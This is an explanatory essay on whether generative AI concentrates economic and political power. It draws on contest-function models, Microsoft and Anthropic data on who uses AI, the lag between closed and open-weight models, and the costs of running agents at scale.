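# Generative AI as a source of power and economic advantage: who gains, and whether individuals will use it for influence

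## The worry and the argument behind it

Generative AI systems produce text, computer code, images or actions on request. The most familiar kind is the chatbot, a program such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answers typed or spoken questions. A newer kind is the agent, which takes a goal, works out the steps and carries them out on a computer, sometimes for hours without anyone watching. These systems can let people produce more, earn more and reach more people than they could unaided. Economists, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies disagree about whether those gains will spread widely or go mostly to a few who then turn them into lasting power.

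Users of generative AI differ greatly in scale. An unemployed person can paste a job advertisement into a free chatbot, add a few lines about past employment, and have a serviceable covering letter within a minute, so an evening that used to yield four applications now yields twenty. According to ITPro's *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount*, Bill McDermott, who runs the American business-software company ServiceNow, told an interviewer in 2026 that the company would otherwise have hired 6,000 more people that year, but AI agents had made this unnecessary while revenue grew as fast as before. That figure may be too high, since ITPro notes that ServiceNow has never grown by so many people in a year. Each of the company's roughly 29,000 employees has at least one agent. A Czech developer of agents, interviewed in iDNES.cz's *AI nechodí na oběd a za hodinu pracuje*, says that Jensen Huang, the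 head of the chipmaker Nvidia, expects his company to have 75,000 staff and 7.5 million agents within ten years, or a hundred agents per person.

A model is the trained program underneath a chatbot or an agent. A frontier model is one of the most capable models existing at a given time, whether or not its maker has released it. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, are available. The makers of other models sell access and can withdraw it. Compute is the computing capacity used to train or run AI. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists it with data and model size as one of AI's basic ingredients. Every running agent uses compute, so AI labour, meaning work that AI systems do in place of people, is limited by both how good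 the model is and how much compute one can pay for.

Power here means the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others would prefer something else. Influence is the part of power that works by changing what others believe, want or decide. A lobbyist who persuades a minister has influence, while the owner of a town's only factory has power over the town without persuading anyone. Economic advantage means having higher income, profit or wealth than others. The concern here is advantage that comes from using AI, as McDermott does, or from owning it, as an AI company's shareholders do.

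### Five premises

Rose Hadshar (2025) gives an unusually full statement of the worry in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a long profile written for a non-profit that advises people on their careers. Its reasoning, with some additions, comes down to an argument with five premises:

1. AI raises what its users can get done.
2. Some people have far more AI, or far better AI, than others.
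3. The gains last when rivals use AI too.
4. Economic advantage turns into political power.
5. Existing checks do not stop this.

The conclusion is that power concentrates: fewer people come to hold a growing share of economic, political, military or informational power.

The case for the first premise starts with how many people large undertakings have always needed. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Whoever leads such an enterprise has to pay these people and convince them that the work is good, or at least acceptable. A leader who can use AI labour instead doesn't need to pay wages or win consent. The first premise therefore has some bearing on the fifth, because the possibility that staff will refuse is a check on leaders.

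Access to AI can be unequal in quality or quantity. 80,000 Hours points out that companies already use some models they have not released, and they could restrict the best ones much further if those became more dangerous or if competition weakened. Even when two people use the same model, it gives more power to someone who can afford ten thousand agents than to someone who can afford only one.

Much of the argument depends on the third premise, that something keeps rivals from catching up. A firm whose competitors copy its methods within a year gets only a head start and perhaps one good year's profit. Of the mechanisms that could preserve a lead, 80,000 Hours worries most about AI that does AI research. The first developer to automate that research could use its models to build better models, repeat the process, and pull away from everyone else. Whether it stayed ahead would depend on how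 strong the feedback was and how closely its rivals followed.

For the step from wealth to politics, the obvious mechanism is that money pays for lobbying and campaigns. 80,000 Hours adds a slower one. Governments at present have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more, pay more tax and rebel less. If a few AI companies supplied most of the state's revenue, that reason would weaken, even in a country that still held elections. (AI might also help a small group seize a government outright, which would bypass the fourth premise altogether.)

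The checks in the last premise include elections, courts, regulators, a free press and competition law. People built them for a world that ran on human labour and in which no one was vastly more capable than everyone else. Most people who hold power now, including voters, stand to lose if it becomes concentrated, and they will defend these checks if they can see that coming. The premise is that their resistance fails or comes too late.

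The conclusion needs all five premises, which together are less likely to be true than any one of them. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33 per cent. But the premises and the conclusion all have stronger and weaker versions. 80,000 Hours is chiefly concerned with extreme power concentration, in which a very small group makes the important decisions about the future and nobody can remove it. That requires strong versions of all the premises, or some way to reach the same outcome without all of them. A society in which AI makes the rich richer and somewhat more influential requires much less, so one can expect it without expecting extreme power concentration.

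### People who voice the worry

Amodei gave a version of it in February 2026, when the podcast host Nikhil Kamath asked whether he was equipped for his position. Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei said it was somewhat random who ended up leading these companies, and that power was concentrating "almost overnight, almost by accident". He named two counterweights: government regulation and a trust with no financial stake that appoints most of Anthropic's board. A month earlier, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had warned of personal fortunes running into the trillions and the political influence they would bring, which is almost exactly the fourth premise.

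Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote on 14 September 2026 that AI progress could go very badly in two ways: people could lose control of AI, or AI could give one person, company or country enormous power (summarised in Scribner 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). On a podcast covered in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he described the second danger as a person, company or country becoming "way too powerful relative to everybody else".

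The economist Paul Krugman, writing from outside the industry, starts with inequality rather than technology. *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (Krugman, July 2026) argues that if AI had arrived in the United States of the 1950s or 1960s, steeply progressive taxes and firm antitrust policy would very likely have contained the damage. In today's United States, a handful of billionaires already hold enormous wealth and political influence, and Krugman expects that to magnify the harm. On this view, much of the fourth and fifth premises was true before chatbots existed. Krugman also allows that the shock of AI might provoke a reaction against oligarchy.

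### The opposite expectation

The contrary view is that cheap tools spread widely and even out the differences between people. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founders, argued this with some enthusiasm in *Power to the people*, written when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o. He observed that electricity, computers and the internet began with governments or armies, passed through companies and reached ordinary people last. Chatbots reached ordinary people first, and he thought ordinary people were getting most of the benefit.

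The explanation was that chatbots had passable but error-prone knowledge of a great many fields. A company already employs lawyers, analysts and programmers, so a chatbot makes it slightly better at what it could already do. A single person is usually expert in one thing at most, so a chatbot gives them abilities they lacked, such as making sense of a contract or writing a small app. Organisations must also fit any new tool around old software, security rules, legal risk and their own bureaucracy. If this is right, the job applicant has gained proportionally more from AI than McDermott has.

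Part of the explanation is out of date. The Czech developer in the iDNES.cz interview dates the change to the turn of 2026, when models became able to operate a computer and keep track of one task for hours. An agent like that can take over a process inside a company, not just help an expert draft faster. Karpathy also said that the levelling holds only while money cannot buy a much better ChatGPT. Larger models, longer computation on each question and many copies working together all tend to make extra money worth spending. Distillation, training a small, cheap model to imitate a large one, tends to have the opposite effect.

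OpenAI has since made this levelling a company plan. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that transformative technologies "can concentrate power, or they can broaden it". They listed a personal AGI for everyone on Earth among OpenAI's three main goals, AGI being AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. Altman thus treats the fear of concentration as a reason to spread the tools. 80,000 Hours grants that power may stay distributed by default. Competition could keep giving everyone smarter models, evening out differences in ability, and the feedback from automated AI research could peter out, letting the laggards catch up.

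Nobody in this dispute denies the first premise. The optimists reject the second, at least as a forecast, and expect the third to prove false along with it.

### Absolute gain and relative advantage

People can agree that AI makes nearly everyone more capable and still disagree about its effect on power, because "better off" can mean either an absolute gain or a relative advantage. A person makes an absolute gain when they can do more than before, whatever others can do. They have a relative advantage when they can do more than their rivals, and they lose it if their rivals improve equally. An applicant who uses AI to write a better letter in less time has made an absolute gain, but whether it leads to a job depends on what the other applicants are using.

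Economists have a simple formula for situations like this, which they call contests. Suppose that two sides compete for one prize, and that one puts in effort *x* and the other effort *y*. The first side's chance of winning is

*p* = *x* / (*x* + *y*)

Gordon Tullock published this model in 1980, and *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) describes it as arguably the most popular in the literature. If both efforts are 1, the first side's chance of winning is 1/2. If both sides double their effort, it is 2/(2 + 2), still 1/2. If only the first side doubles, it is 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, lists lobbying, political campaigns, advertising and litigation among the settings where economists use such formulas, and people seek influence in these settings too.

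Jia and colleagues treat effort in the formula as something each side produces from labour, money and other inputs, and AI can be another input. If AI multiplies the first side's work by *a* and the second side's by *b*, and both put in the same hours, the first side's chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*). This chance depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, so it stays the same if both sides' tools become a hundred times better.

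With more than two competitors, each person's chance of winning is calculated by dividing their own effort by everyone's total effort. If a hundred equally matched applicants compete for one post, each has a 1 in 100 chance. An applicant who alone doubles their effort has a 2 in 101 chance, nearly twice as high. If all hundred double their effort, each is back at 1 in 100. If only one doesn't, that applicant's chance falls to 1 in 199. People may therefore have to adopt a tool just to stay where they were, so heavy use is poor evidence that users are getting ahead.

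Rivals seldom start out equal, and when they don't, it matters how the tool helps. Suppose the stronger side starts with an effort of 2 and the weaker with 1.

| What AI does | Stronger side's effort | Weaker side's effort | Stronger side's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Doubles both | 4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Adds 3 to both | 5 | 4 | 5/9 |
| Doubles only the weaker | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
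| Doubles only the stronger | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |

Karpathy's expectation fits the third row. When a chatbot gives everyone the same passable legal knowledge, people who had none gain the most in proportion to what they had. If a tool instead multiplies what people already have, such as skill, staff or money, the stronger side keeps the same proportional lead.

A small edge in AI is worth much more in contests where nearly everything goes to whoever is ahead. Economists model how sharply a contest rewards the larger effort by raising both sides' efforts to a power *m*. If one side in an even contest doubles its effort and the other does not, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 67 per cent when *m* = 1, and to 89 per cent when *m* = 3.

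The other refinement replaces the ratio of the efforts with the difference between them. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed this formula for the chance of winning: *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(*k*(*y* − *x*))), where *k* sets how much a given lead counts. With *k* = 1, a side that leads by 2 to 1 wins 73 per cent of the time. If both efforts double, so that it leads by 4 to 2, it wins 88 per cent of the time. In such a contest, a tool that multiplies everyone's effort equally helps the side that is already ahead. Hirshleifer thought the difference version suited struggles in which information is imperfect and the loser has somewhere to retreat to. The examples were mostly military, though Hirshleifer extended the point to lawsuits and political campaigns.

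Much of what people do with AI doesn't involve competing with anyone. Someone who uses a chatbot to understand a medical bill is better off however many others do the same. The formula also assumes a fixed prize, so it leaves out any growth in the number of jobs or the size of the economy. Power does involve competition, since by definition it means getting one's way when others would prefer something else. People can also become better off without gaining power. 80,000 Hours considers a future in which most people live better than the very richest do today but have no say in how anything is run.

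## How many people use generative AI, and how well

Economists call the spread of a technology through a population its diffusion, and they measure it by who uses the technology and how much. Diffusion is directly relevant to the second premise, that some people have far more or far better AI than others. A farmer without electricity cannot use a chatbot, an office worker with a fast connection may never have tried one, and a colleague who uses one every day may still get little out of it. Researchers can count users fairly well, but they have only rough ways to measure skill.

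### Access

Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics for taking part in the AI economy. These basics include electricity and internet access. In the Global North (roughly, the rich countries), 98.1 per cent of people have electricity and 90.1 per cent use the internet, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). In the Global South (the rest), the figures are 88.9 and 65.7 per cent. The names are a little misleading, as Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* (2026) points out, since the North includes Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

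By a rough estimate, more than half of the gap in AI use between North and South comes from people who are offline. In early 2026, 27.5 per cent of working-age people in the North and 15.4 per cent in the South used generative AI, a gap of 12 points. Dividing by the share online gives about 31 AI users for every hundred internet users in the North and 23 in the South. If internet users in the South used AI at the Northern rate, the South's figure would rise to about 20 per cent, and the gap would still be 7 to 8 points. But the internet figures are for 2024 and cover all ages, and Microsoft already adjusts its estimates of AI use for internet access, so its method creates some of the link between the two.

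A person with a good connection also needs a model that works in their language. On a benchmark based on South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5, once the best model available to free ChatGPT users, scored 16. GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 25.9 per cent of working-age South Koreans used generative AI. A year later the share was 40.6 per cent, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* (2026). Better Korean was probably not the only cause, as Microsoft also credits government policy and a craze in April 2025 for turning pictures into the style of Japan's Studio Ghibli.

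Price also keeps some people from using generative AI, though less than it used to. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers an open-weight model and a free chatbot that requires no credit card. Microsoft estimates that use of DeepSeek is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions.

### Use

Microsoft's main measure is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. Microsoft starts with telemetry, the activity records that software sends back to its maker, with identifying details removed. It then adjusts the totals for each country's population, internet access, and the market shares of devices and operating systems. The figures for the second quarter of 2026, the latest available, come from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026).

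| Period | World | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% |

Generative AI use is highest in countries that do not build the best models. In the second quarter, the United Arab Emirates led with 73.3 per cent of people using it, followed by Singapore with 64.3 per cent. The United States ranked 21st, and its share in the first quarter was 31.3 per cent.

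These percentages are compatible with company announcements of a billion users or more. The world has about 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64, and 18.8 per cent of them is about a billion. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) gave a higher count, more than 1.2 billion, when the percentages implied between 800 and 900 million. That count included everyone who had ever used an AI tool, even people who tried one once in 2023 and never went back. Companies' own totals may also include teenagers under 15 and pensioners, and someone who uses ChatGPT at home and Microsoft's Copilot at work appears in both companies' totals.

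Microsoft counts anyone who visits any of 19 tracked tools even once as a user, according to Forsal.pl. Someone who asked for one birthday poem therefore counts the same as a programmer who runs paid agents all day.

The measure also covers some people better than others. The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) explains that the data come mainly from Windows computers and Microsoft products such as Bing and Copilot. They only partly cover Apple devices, and consolidated data are missing for China, Russia and Iran. Many people in poorer countries go online only by phone, so Microsoft probably relies most on its adjustments where use is lowest.

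China affects the South's average more than any other country because it has nearly a billion working-age people, roughly a quarter of the South's total. Microsoft put Chinese use at 16.4 per cent in the first quarter, but official Chinese statistics are much higher. If the share were 30 per cent, the South's average would rise by about three points, closing a quarter of the gap with the North. ETN reports that Microsoft will include more AI services in its next edition and expects China's figure in particular to rise. The gap may then appear to narrow simply because Microsoft is counting more people who were already using AI.

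Even Microsoft's American figure may be too low. Anthropic (2025) cites a finding that 40 per cent of American employees report using AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023. About seven in ten Americans aged 15 to 64 have a job, so these employees alone would make up 28 per cent of the working-age population. Microsoft's total for the United States in the second half of 2025 was 28.3 per cent, which should also include students, the unemployed and everyone who uses AI only at home. Either Microsoft's telemetry misses many users or employees count more things as AI than Microsoft does, and it may well be some of both.

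### How unequal use is between places

Microsoft counts each person once, however much they use AI. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports, tracks how much people use its Claude models. For most editions, Anthropic had Claude classify about a million conversations from its consumer product, so that researchers saw only aggregated results.

Anthropic (2026) compares places by dividing each one's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means that a place uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. In data from June 2026, Australia scored 6.40, Uruguay 1.89, Brazil 0.96 and Haiti 0.14, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* (2026). The average Australian of working age used Claude about 46 times as much as the average Haitian of working age. In November 2025, India accounted for 5.8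 per cent of all use of Claude's consumer product, second only to the United States, according to Anthropic's brief on the country. But India's score was about one-third, because nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people live there.

The Gini coefficient condenses a whole set of scores into a single number, which is 0 when every place uses the same amount and close to 1 when one place out of many does all the using. It can be worked out as

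*G* = *D* / (*n* × *T*)

where *n* is the number of places, *T* is their total use, and *D* is the sum of the differences between every pair of places. Suppose that four places use 10 units between them. If their amounts are 1, 2, 2 and 5, the six differences are 1, 1, 4, 0, 3 and 3, which add up to 12, so *G* = 12/(4 × 10) = 0.30.

| Use in each of four places | Sum of differences | Gini |
|---|---|---|
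| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 2, 5 | 12 | 0.30 |
| 0, 1, 3, 6 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10 | 30 | 0.75 |

American states now resemble the second row, and countries the third. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.37 to 0.29 for states and rose from 0.46 to 0.50 for countries, according to *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (Business Data Solutions, 2026), a summary of the edition that Anthropic published in March. That edition also reports that, after adjusting for population, the top five states' share of use fell from 30 to 24 per cent, while the top 20 countries' share rose from 45 to 48 per cent (Anthropic, 2026).

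National income accounts for much of the difference between countries. Between states, jobs matter more. In the January edition, Anthropic found that the share of workers in computing and mathematical occupations accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation. Anthropic also forecast when the states would become equal. In its model, every state's score moves toward 1, and each quarter's score is the previous quarter's raised to a fixed power β, which is less than 1. Anthropic estimated β at about 0.77 from the changes between August and November 2025. A state that starts at 2 would then fall to 2^0.77, or about 1.7, after three months and to about 1.3 after a year. Anthropic took a β of 0.99 as typical of important twentieth-century technologies, and at that rate the same state would still be at 1.4 after 17 years.

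On this basis, Anthropic expected use per person to become equal within two to five years, but warned that one quarter's change was limited evidence. Based on the February data, it lengthened the forecast to between five and nine years.

There is also little evidence for the rise in inequality between countries. Anthropic found almost no change between August and November, so nearly all of the increase must have come in the next three months. The comparison counts every country equally, whatever its population, and covers only Anthropic's customers, so a poor country where many people take up DeepSeek will appear to fall behind. The February sample also coincided with Anthropic's advertising around the Super Bowl, which brought in many first-time users, according to Business Data Solutions. That campaign could have helped to even out use across American states and raised American use relative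 to other countries. However, Microsoft's data, which have quite different flaws, also show rich countries adding users faster than poor ones, in percentage points.

### Whether people get better with practice

If people learn to use AI well only by using it, those who start early will have an advantage that latecomers cannot get immediately by opening a free account. Anthropic looked for this advantage by comparing people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. Judging from the transcripts, Claude rated 73.1 per cent of the longer-standing users' conversations as successful, against 66.7 per cent for newer users, according to Business Data Solutions' summary.

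Experienced users might have an advantage only because they ask for tasks that are easier for Claude. To test this, Anthropic compared people only with others who had asked for the same narrow kind of task, such as financial analysis and valuation of specific companies. The advantage fell from about 5 points in the simplest analysis to about 3. It was about 4 when Anthropic also controlled for the model people chose, their country, and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

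None of these comparisons can show that a given person improved, because the two groups are different people. Those who signed up early may have been more skilled from the start. One of Anthropic's own findings suggests this, since the schooling needed to understand a user's messages rises by almost a year for each year since they signed up. A year of using a chatbot seems unlikely to change anyone's writing that much, though people may bring it more difficult work as they come to trust it.

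People who get poor results may also give up, which would remove them from Anthropic's data on current conversations. Suppose that half of all new users succeed 60 per cent of the time and the other half 74 per cent, for an average of 67 per cent. The average among those remaining rises to 69 per cent if half of the weaker group gives up within six months, and to 74 per cent if all of them do, even though nobody has learned anything. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. Following the same people from their first week would be a much better test, although the models would be improving during that time too.

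Claude also rates success from transcripts, which show whether users seemed to get what they asked for, but usually not whether a contract held up or a customer bought anything. Learning by doing is a plausible explanation of the gap, but the data fit the other explanations about as well.

### Differences within countries

Microsoft's national averages don't show differences between people in the same country. Anthropic's data give some indication of these differences, but only among people who already use Claude.

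Use also differs with how well the work is paid. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) matched work conversations to the occupations that normally do such tasks. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, as those matched to the worst-paid third. People also sent about one and a half times as many messages in these conversations, so they were not simply leaving more to Claude. However, the matching is based on the task, and the person doing it may have a different job. For example, a shop assistant's request for a marketing plan would be matched to marketing managers.

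Well-educated people may get more from AI because of how they phrase their requests. Anthropic estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each request and each reply. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.87, and replies averaged about one year higher than requests. Part of the correlation comes from the subject matter, since recipes need simpler language than academic papers whoever is asking, and a reply in plain words can be just as useful as a sophisticated one. But if well-educated people generally get more sophisticated help, AI multiplies the advantages they already have, which preserves the stronger side's lead in a contest. In January, Anthropic similarly suggested that countries with better-educated populations may gain more from AI even where equal numbers of people use it.

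The largest differences in the June edition were between men and women. Women made up 12 per cent of the roughly 9,700 people whose survey answers Anthropic linked to their use of Claude. Their share of all Claude users may be different, because people could decline to answer, Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions, and about 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American workers.

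Women also used Claude differently from men in similar occupations. The share of their sessions in Claude Code, an agent used mainly for programming, was 6.3 percentage points lower, and the share in which they handed over a task with little further input was 7.3 points lower. They went back and forth with Claude more and spent more time in chat.

Going back and forth with AI isn't obviously worse than delegating to it, because the longer-standing users in the February data went back and forth more and delegated less. That finding came from a chat product, though, and agents change how much work a person can hand over. Anthropic found that producing a blog post or article typically takes 13 rounds of messages in a chat but a single human prompt in Claude Code. If agents come to do most of the work, people who seldom use them will get less work done by AI, however good they are at chatting.

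### Which gaps are closing

The gap between North and South is growing in percentage points, but the ratio between them has barely changed. The gap widened from 9.8 points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026, while the North's share went from 1.75 to 1.78 times the South's. Use grew by about a quarter in both. A gap in points normally widens while a technology is new, because the leaders have more users to build on, and narrows once they run out of non-users. Even the United Arab Emirates had not reached that stage by June 2026, since its share rose by 3.2 points in the latest quarter.

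In contests, the ratio between North and South usually matters more than the absolute gap, so Microsoft's figures give little sign that the South is falling further behind, though they don't show it catching up. The South already has roughly two-thirds of the users because about four-fifths of the world's working-age people live there.

Use has clearly become more even between American states, though the change has slowed. Claude use per person became less even between countries in early 2026, but that is based on a single quarter. The gaps between men and women and between long-time and new users were each measured only once, so it is unclear whether they are growing or shrinking. Today's beginners should close much of the gap with long-time users within months if it comes mostly from practice, but practice alone will not close it if early users were simply more educated or more technical.

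## Who gets the strongest models, and how much of them

Two people whom Microsoft counts equally as users may differ in how good their model is and how much AI labour they can pay for. Among people who can spare $20 a month, model quality varies less than one might expect, but the difference in how much AI labour they can buy can be very large.

### What a subscription buys

Chatbot companies generally offer a free version with a weaker model or tight limits on use, and charge a monthly fee for more. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, its researcher Noam Brown announced that $20 a month now bought access to a model better than the best humans in some domains. At that price, a student can use the same model as a hedge fund manager. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcement in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and complains that Astra solves extremely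 hard problems but often misjudges what its user wants.

Karpathy expected AI's levelling effect to last only while money could not buy a much better ChatGPT. That condition nearly holds for the models on sale, but users can also choose how much computation a model uses on a question. Mowshowitz notes that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, leads one widely used ranking only at its maximum setting and ties with the other top models one setting lower. People can therefore buy slightly better answers by paying extra for computation on every question.

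More companies now charge by usage. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, sells a coding assistant, Copilot, with plans at $10 and $39 a month. It began metering subscribers' tokens on 1 June 2026, according to AI Central's *The Agentic Bill Comes Due*. Each interaction used to count as one request, but the cost now depends on the model and the number of tokens, according to Observer's *GitHub COO Kyle Daigle Says the Real A.I. Coding Battle Is About More Than Code* (2026). A long task on a strong model therefore uses up a subscriber's allowance much sooner than a short task on a weak one.

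### Models that outsiders cannot buy

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to chosen partners. The model can find a huge range of security flaws in software, and under a programme called Project Glasswing, the partners use AI to find and patch such flaws. The main argument for restricting the model is that attackers could use the same ability to break in. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, points to the model and the programme as early signs that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI. If so, the choice of partners also determines whose software becomes safe first.

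Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, went on general sale around 9 June 2026, but some people had it earlier. Jarred Sumner joined Anthropic in December 2025, when it bought Bun, the program he created for running JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes his use of a pre-release version of Fable 5 for much of a project that ended on 14 May, almost four weeks before the model's public release. His colleagues may have had it for longer.

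OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models, a measure of how well they predict text, which gives some indication of how far its internal models are ahead of its released ones. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz interprets the figures as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The later stages, which teach it to reason and carry out tasks, accounted for almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. The figures therefore show that OpenAI has a stronger unreleased model, but they don't measure how much more work that model could do.

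Governments can restrict access too. Gergely Orosz's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that US export controls made Fable unavailable for a time in the summer of 2026. A business that relied on the model would have had to find another at short notice.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so outsiders can get models at least as good as the best open-weight models already released, whatever companies and governments decide.

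*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. It uses scores from one fixed index, so models from different years can be compared. For each open-weight model, the lag runs from the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Several other leading open-weight releases since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out.

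An open-weight model's lag is shortest at release and grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi's lag was 64 days at release and had grown to 93 by 3 December. By then, Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 368.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, includes these waits by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time between that date and the day being measured, and it averaged four months. Epoch AI's scores combine many benchmarks and have some error, so it repeatedly resampled the benchmark results at random and recalculated the scores. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

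That test is lenient because a model that loses in 94 of 100 samples still passes. When Epoch AI required the best estimate for the open-weight model to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

Both methods rely largely on benchmarks whose questions are public, and developers can tune their models to do well on these. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Private benchmarks are probably closer to ordinary work, where nobody has seen the questions in advance. Open models are even further behind the models that developers use internally before release. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out 175 days after Fable 5 and more than 200 days after Sumner was using it inside Anthropic.

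It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's estimate of four months is slightly more than the three-month average it found for January 2023 to October 2025. But the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

Open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, according to a Mozilla analysis reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would take the lead in roughly a year.

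More recent news makes that unlikely. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies. American developers have also made it harder to distil their models (train other models on their output). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months.

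Even a model with free weights can require expensive hardware. The files of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up for serving it has at least 64 AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top. Most people who want a strong open-weight model therefore pay a hosting company to run it, and hosting companies depend on a few suppliers of chips and cloud computing.

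### How agents turn money into work

The user's time limits how much a chatbot can do. The user has to read each answer and type the next question, so a second subscription adds little. An agent can keep working while its user sleeps, and a user with enough money can run many at once. Providers charge for the tokens each agent reads and writes. If a job divides into parts that agents can do separately, a larger budget buys more work without any hiring or training.

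Sumner's rewrite of Bun is an unusually well documented example. Bun was about 535,000 lines of Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes had caused many of its crashes. Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, a language that prevents many such mistakes. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig into Rust, had the result written up as a guide, and tried the process on three files before agents translated all 1,448.

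For each file, one agent wrote the new version, two looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 agents worked in parallel and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The agents had to fix about 16,000 errors before the program would compile, and then had to fix many test failures. Sumner spent most of the time reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. The new version passed all of Bun's tests and replaced the old one after 11 days.

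The AI work cost about $165,000 at API prices, the metered rates companies charge when software uses their models directly. Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers who knew the code well a year. Leaving out Sumner's own time, the agents were cheaper if each engineer would have cost more than $55,000. American engineers cost far more than that, though engineers in many poorer countries cost less. Tokens cost about the same everywhere, so replacing people with agents saves the most money where wages are high.

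At API prices, the rewrite cost $165,000 over 11 days. That would cover $20-a-month ChatGPT subscriptions for more than 22,000 people over the same period.

However, the comparison overstates the difference in AI labour, because heavy users of flat-rate plans get far more usage than the same money would buy at API prices. The Tom's Hardware article *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes how the developer Maurice Heumann used agents to reconstruct the source code of a 2009 video game, *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. Heumann estimated that the work would cost $200,000 to $250,000 at API prices but about €1,200 with subscriptions, or roughly €400 a month.

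| Project | Who directed it | Time | AI bill at metered prices | The same sum in months at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | One engineer | 11 days | About $165,000 | 8,250 |
| *Modern Warfare 2* | One developer with a team | Three months | $200,000–250,000 | 10,000–12,500 |

Heumann's subscriptions came at a discount of more than 99 per cent. At the same discount, the bill for Bun would have been under $1,650. A single $20 plan would have hit its usage limits long before the work was done, but a determined person with a few hundred euros a month can currently obtain AI labour that would cost six figures at API prices. AI companies decide how long this lasts, and GitHub's move to metering suggests that they may not keep offering such generous terms.

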